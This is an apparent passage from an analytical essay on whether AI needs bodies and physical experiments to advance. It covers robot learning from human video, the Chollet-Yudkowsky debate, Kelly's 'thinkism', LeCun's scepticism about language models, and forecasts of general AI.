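The human video helped only because the model already had broad experience with robots. When the team repeated the tests on models with little or no robot training, adding human video did not help. Those models represented human and robot movements separately, and the representations overlapped more as the robot training became more varied. The model apparently needed to control robots in many situations before it could treat a human hand as another kind of robot hand.

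One of their tests bears on Dreyfus's argument. For the two tidying tasks, one part of the system chose the next step in words and a second part turned the words into movement. When only the first part had learned from human video, the second often misinterpreted the instructions. Told to pick up the spice bottle, it might pick up one already on the tray. The system did better when both parts had learned from the video, so the recorded movements taught it something the verbal instructions didn't.

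Kareer and colleagues also tested transfer from one robot to another. They used a different model of arm to record 400 demonstrations of clearing a table, about seven and a half hours of data. Both these demonstrations and human video improved the target robot's performance, but neither helped as much as recordings from the target robot. On the egg and dresser tasks, though, human video was nearly as good as the target robot's own recordings.

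The model learned when to open and close its gripper entirely from robots, because the researchers found it hard to judge from video how far a person's hand was open. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with far more video. They tested a vision-language-action model and a world action model, which predicts future video as well as movements. For each, they kept the amount of robot training fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours.

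With more human video, both models became better at predicting where a robot's wrist should go. On recordings from a real robot, their errors fell by about 20%. But they did not consistently get better at predicting how the wrist should turn or where the fingertips should be. In simulated kitchen tasks, the success rates rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so either rise could be due to chance, although both are in the same direction.

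The models learned from the web and from watching people what objects are, what a task involves and roughly where to move. They still depended on robots to learn gripping and fine finger movements. Part of the reason may be poor measurement. Yuan and colleagues suggest that errors in tracking human hands hide small movements, a problem that better cameras or gloves could reduce. They also suggest that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object, and better recordings of people would not remove that difference.

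Some researchers expect the need for robot data to shrink. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes a trend towards learning mainly from human video, with robot data as only "a thin alignment layer". V-JEPA 2 fits that description with its 62 hours of robot data, but Kareer and colleagues found that their 14 hours of human video were useful only after extensive training on robots.

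Current robots perform much better on tasks they have practised. *WLA³* (2026) reports that its model succeeded 81.9% of the time on six tasks with a real robot under changed lighting, backgrounds or object positions. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the model in the human-video study, succeeded about 66% of the time. Both had trained on robot demonstrations of those tasks. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested π0.5 and four other models on tasks they had not trained for, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. When something hid or covered the object, success fell below 20%. The gap between the two studies is large, but it doesn't measure exactly what practice adds because the tasks differ.

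Most tests on real robots are still small. *X2Real* (2026) attributes this to the limited number of robots and places to test them. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports more than 800 attempts with seven models, which took over 20 hours. Even so, each model could try each version of each task only once.

According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), these models usually cope better with new lighting and backgrounds than with a moved camera or different starting positions. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) cites a similar finding for models that also predict video, which handle changes in lighting and layout fairly well but remain vulnerable to changes in geometry. Pictures from the web show objects in many kinds of light and against many backgrounds, but they don't show how a particular robot's commands will move its hand across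 its own camera's view.

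## What follows for forecasts of what AI will be able to do?

Robots still fail at most household tasks they have not practised, while language models write software and prove theorems. People draw opposite forecasts from facts like these. Some take from *That Alien Message* the idea that a good enough reasoner needs very little data, and conclude that such a reasoner would make discoveries at enormous speed. Others conclude that a machine's abilities must level off below ours because it has no body. Chollet and Yudkowsky argued about both forecasts in 2017.

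### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet wrote an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until people are far behind. He objected that the idea treats intelligence as something a brain has by itself. He imagined putting a newborn human brain into an octopus. The brain is built for hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, so he doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or even survive more than a few days.

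Chollet thought culture mattered as much as the body. He wrote that children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He concluded that improving a machine's "brain" alone could not make it much more intelligent. In a later AI Podcast interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he added that whenever one part of an intelligent system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

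Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He wrote that he knew of no major technical writer, including himself and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who claimed that problem-solving can go on independently of its environment. His own story is consistent with this, because its physicists wait decades for new grids. He does believe that a very good reasoner needs little contact with the world. Chollet's examples show that some contact is necessary, but they don't establish how much.

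Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats chance on average over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that we don't face every possible problem. In our world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will probably land heads again. He compared Laplace's rule, which starts with no information about the coin, with a predictor that is given the coin's 73% chance of heads in advance. Over 1,000 flips with 730 heads, the informed predictor loses about 841 bits and Laplace's rule about 846, so the advance information reduces the loss by about 5 bits. Learning to control eight limbs would also take some experience, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to think it would take three decades rather than three days.

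He suggested that a network could practise on randomly generated bodies until it could quickly learn any body of that kind. LocoFormer did almost exactly this for walking and rolling eight years later, but grasping has proved harder.

Yudkowsky relied most on AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. It played about 4.9 million games against itself, which would take someone playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It needed that much experience, and could get it in three days only because a computer can simulate Go perfectly from the rules. Nobody can yet simulate a cell or an economy that way. The example is therefore good evidence for rapid progress on problems that a computer can simulate this well, but weak evidence about other problems.

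### When thinking is not the slow part

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His essay *Thinkism*, published in The Technium on his website, quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and has a working nanodevice two days later. Kelly replies that no intelligence could discover how a cell ages just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. The necessary data don't exist until somebody does the experiments, and nobody can speed up the cells' metabolism.

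How much this matters depends on how much of a project's time goes on things that faster thinking can't shorten. If that share is f, then even instant thinking would make the project at most 1/f times as fast:

| Share of time that faster thinking can't shorten | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times |

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that thinking and routine mathematical work account for 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI might speed it up tenfold. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and suggests that progress might be 50 times as fast. That would require that only about 2% of the time in AI research today is spent waiting for computers and other things that faster thinking can't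 speed up. He gives no evidence that the share is so low.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, again a speedup of about tenfold. cpwalker points out in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* that Amodei lists the speed of the real world and the scarcity of data among the things that limit intelligence. Amodei and Kelly agree that experiments take time, but disagree about how much of the total time they take.

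Better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds works, and a test on cells takes three months. Each test can cover a mixture of compounds, but its yes-or-no result can be counted on to rule out only half of the remaining compounds at best. A researcher who runs one test at a time and has no reason to favour any compound needs about ten tests, or two and a half years. If theory narrows the list to eight, three tests are enough, and the search takes nine months. A laboratory with the equipment to test all 1,000 compounds separately at once needs only three months, even without theory. But nobody can finish in less than three months unless theory alone identifies the compound.

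Protein folding, the problem in Kelly's scenario, has since provided evidence for both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them, and a prediction takes minutes or hours, while an experiment can take months. But AlphaFold 2 could work this quickly because it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had spent half a century working out.

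The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend Kelly's point from experiments to the use of AI. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI systems lie outside the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a hospital must change its procedures and satisfy its regulators before a better model makes a difference to its patients. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to adopt it first. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

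Narayanan and Kapoor say that their forecast of slow change doesn't depend on AI's abilities hitting a wall, and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it. Their position is consistent, but it means that no benchmark result can count against the forecast. Their prediction about forecasting events such as elections is easier to test. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people, because good forecasters with simple tools already extract almost everything the available data contain. Yudkowsky believes nearly the opposite, that people use only a small part of the information in their data. Both could be right about different problems, since an election depends on millions of unrecorded decisions, while a falling apple obeys one simple law.

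### Machines in the laboratory

Recent work in biology and chemistry gives some idea of how much of the research process AI does not speed up. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems that propose research, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. Both did in hours what usually takes a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. People still carried out Robin's laboratory experiments, and a candidate treatment has years of clinical trials ahead of it.

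Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes checking AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science. Chollet's argument predicts this, but a new bottleneck doesn't mean progress has stopped. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, objected that science has long been accelerating because each advance supplies tools for the next.

It can also be hard to tell who did the slow experimental work. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), how much of the work was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the case shows what a language model can do with other people's experiments, much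 as AlphaFold did, but it is poor evidence that a model can make discoveries without them.

Automated laboratories let a program carry out physical experiments. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days by mixing and heating powders, measuring the results with X-rays and choosing the next recipe. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the measurements and argued that none of the materials was new. They thought the software had often mistaken the X-ray pattern of a known compound for that of a new one. If they are right, the A-Lab's sensor model was not good enough to identify what its robots had made, even though they could work around the clock.

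A later experiment had a simpler measure of success, the cost of making a protein outside living cells. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had cut this cost by 40%. The model proposed mixtures, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The work took about 36,000 reactions and covered a single protein. GPT-5 has no body of its own, but the laboratory served as one, and the model reached its result through many physical trials.

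Most laboratories still depend on manual work, which good advice may not improve. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology tasks either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the group with language models (about four people) completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of the other group (about five). The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic effect but not a useful one. The trial is also weak evidence about 2026 models, which are much stronger and which no comparable trial seems to have tested.

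Data are scarcer in biology than on the web. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Scientists weigh what AI really knows at Daesung science forum* reports a talk by the mathematician Kim Jae-kyoung about predicting what happens when two genes change at once. Adding up the known effects of the two single changes gave better predictions than five well-known AI models. If one change raises some quantity by 2 and the other lowers it by 0.5, this method predicts a rise of 1.5. It can't represent any interaction between the genes. The AI models could in principle have learned such interactions, but evidently hadn't. Another speaker at the forum said the cost of one experiment in his laboratory had fallen from about $200 a sample to about $20, which allows many more tests. For problems like Kim's, cheaper experiments may help more than a better reasoner.

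### "Language is easy"

Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of the view that there is a limit to what language models can achieve. He won the Turing Award in 2018 and left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. At Davos in January, he argued that language models succeed "because language is easy" (Fortune, 2026). They can pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but we still have no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. In September, he told students in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

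LeCun supports this with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 described in November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes and concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

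The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A byte of video usually contains far less that is worth learning than a byte of text, since most of each frame repeats the one before. People born blind receive none of these 115 terabytes and still grow up with human intelligence, though they have touch, hearing and a body. Machines can also pool their video, and a thousand robots working eight hours a day collect 16,000 hours of it in two days. The leading models already train on images as well as text, so even if LeCun is right about text alone, his argument may not reveal a limit on the systems that companies now build.

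LeCun made a more specific complaint in April, that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their own actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). That has been harder to defend since September, when GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of most ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them. In October he was still saying that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He still has a good case when it comes to robots, as opposed to games on a screen. He also has a stake in the outcome, since investors have put more than $1 billion into AMI Labs, just as Amodei has a stake in language models.

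The roboticist Hans Moravec described the same pattern as LeCun long before language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks soon afterwards, he explained it by how long each skill had been evolving. We see and move so well that we don't notice how hard it is, while abstract thought seems hard because we are not yet very good at it.

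Moravec's paradox is about the order in which machines acquire skills, and it doesn't imply that they will stop acquiring them. Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. Mathematics has followed the order he described. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, that it then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problems take specialists hours or days. A machine evidently doesn't need a body to solve them, whatever a body contributes to human mathematics.

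Driving fits the pattern as well. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a 2022 exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that driving looks easy, with a simple goal and only three things to control, yet AI seemed years if not decades from surpassing people at it despite enormous investment. Aaronson replied that they were disagreeing about timescale. He said a nineteenth-century sceptic could have listed everything a digital computer would have to do and shown how hard each item was, and would have been right for the next hundred years but wrong in the long run. Waymo has since carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Its cars don't go everywhere, so LeCun's remark about self-driving still stands, but they suggest that full self-driving is more likely to be slow to arrive than impossible.

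### What the forecasts ask for

Forecasts of "general" AI differ in whether they require a body at all. The forecasting site Metaculus has two popular questions, both of which require a single system to do everything on a list:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Conversation | Pass a fairly easy typed Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, including images and sound |
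| Knowledge and reasoning | Resolve ambiguous pronouns; do well on a school mathematics exam from pictures of the pages | Do well in every subject of a broad exam; solve interview-level programming problems |
| Acting | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions |

The conversation test and the exams are also much harder in the second question, so the gap of about four years can't be read as the extra time that forecasters think a body will take. The date depends on whichever item a system passes last. If forecasters expected a system to pass the two-hour conversation in 2031 and build the car in 2032, the robot task would account for only one year of the gap. The two questions also have different forecasters, about 1,800 for one and 1,900 for the other. Somebody also has to run these tests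 before either question can resolve, and a company with a capable system may see no reason to do so.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute leaves robots out of its definition of general AI, which is a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its panel of experts gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 2047.

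These dates are at least 14 years later than the Metaculus date for a system that must build a model car. The forecasts came from different people, but the different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Outperforming nine in ten professionals at every desk job is much harder than passing four tests, even though one of those tests is physical. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, so its dates may be too late.

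LeCun's forecast is closer to the Metaculus crowd's than his tone suggests. He said at Brown that within five years people might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. That puts its arrival after April 2031, and the Metaculus median for a general system is a year and a half after that date. The two forecasts are compatible, though LeCun and the forecasters may mean different things by general intelligence. LeCun does reject the claim that language models will reach human-level intelligence.

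### Sorting the tasks

Forecasters can make better predictions by asking whether each task requires handling physical objects and how long it takes to find out if an attempt has worked.

| Task | What an attempt has to wait for | Does it need hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | A proof checker, often for seconds | No |
| Predict an election | The election | No |
| Find a drug | Cells for weeks, then patients for years | Yes, but anyone's |
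| Tidy an unfamiliar kitchen | The robot, for a few minutes | Yes, the machine's own |

Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero is strongest for proving theorems. A system can attempt millions of proofs and learn from each one if it writes them in a form that software can check. Much programming is similar, although a developer can't learn from a test suite whether customers will like the product.

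As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, neither faster thinking nor a body helps an election forecaster much once they have used the available data. New polls would help, and people or machines can collect them.

Kelly's argument applies to drug development. An AI can leave the pipetting to technicians or to a laboratory like Ginkgo's, so its lack of a body is a minor obstacle. But a trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, even if an AI designed it.

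LeCun and Moravec have the best case in the kitchen. Kelly's argument hardly applies there, because each attempt takes only minutes. Thousands of robots could practise at once, and a skill one robot learned could be copied to every other robot with the same body. Progress in the kitchen depends mainly on how many robots people build, how often the robots break things, and how well skills transfer from one kitchen or kind of hand to the next.
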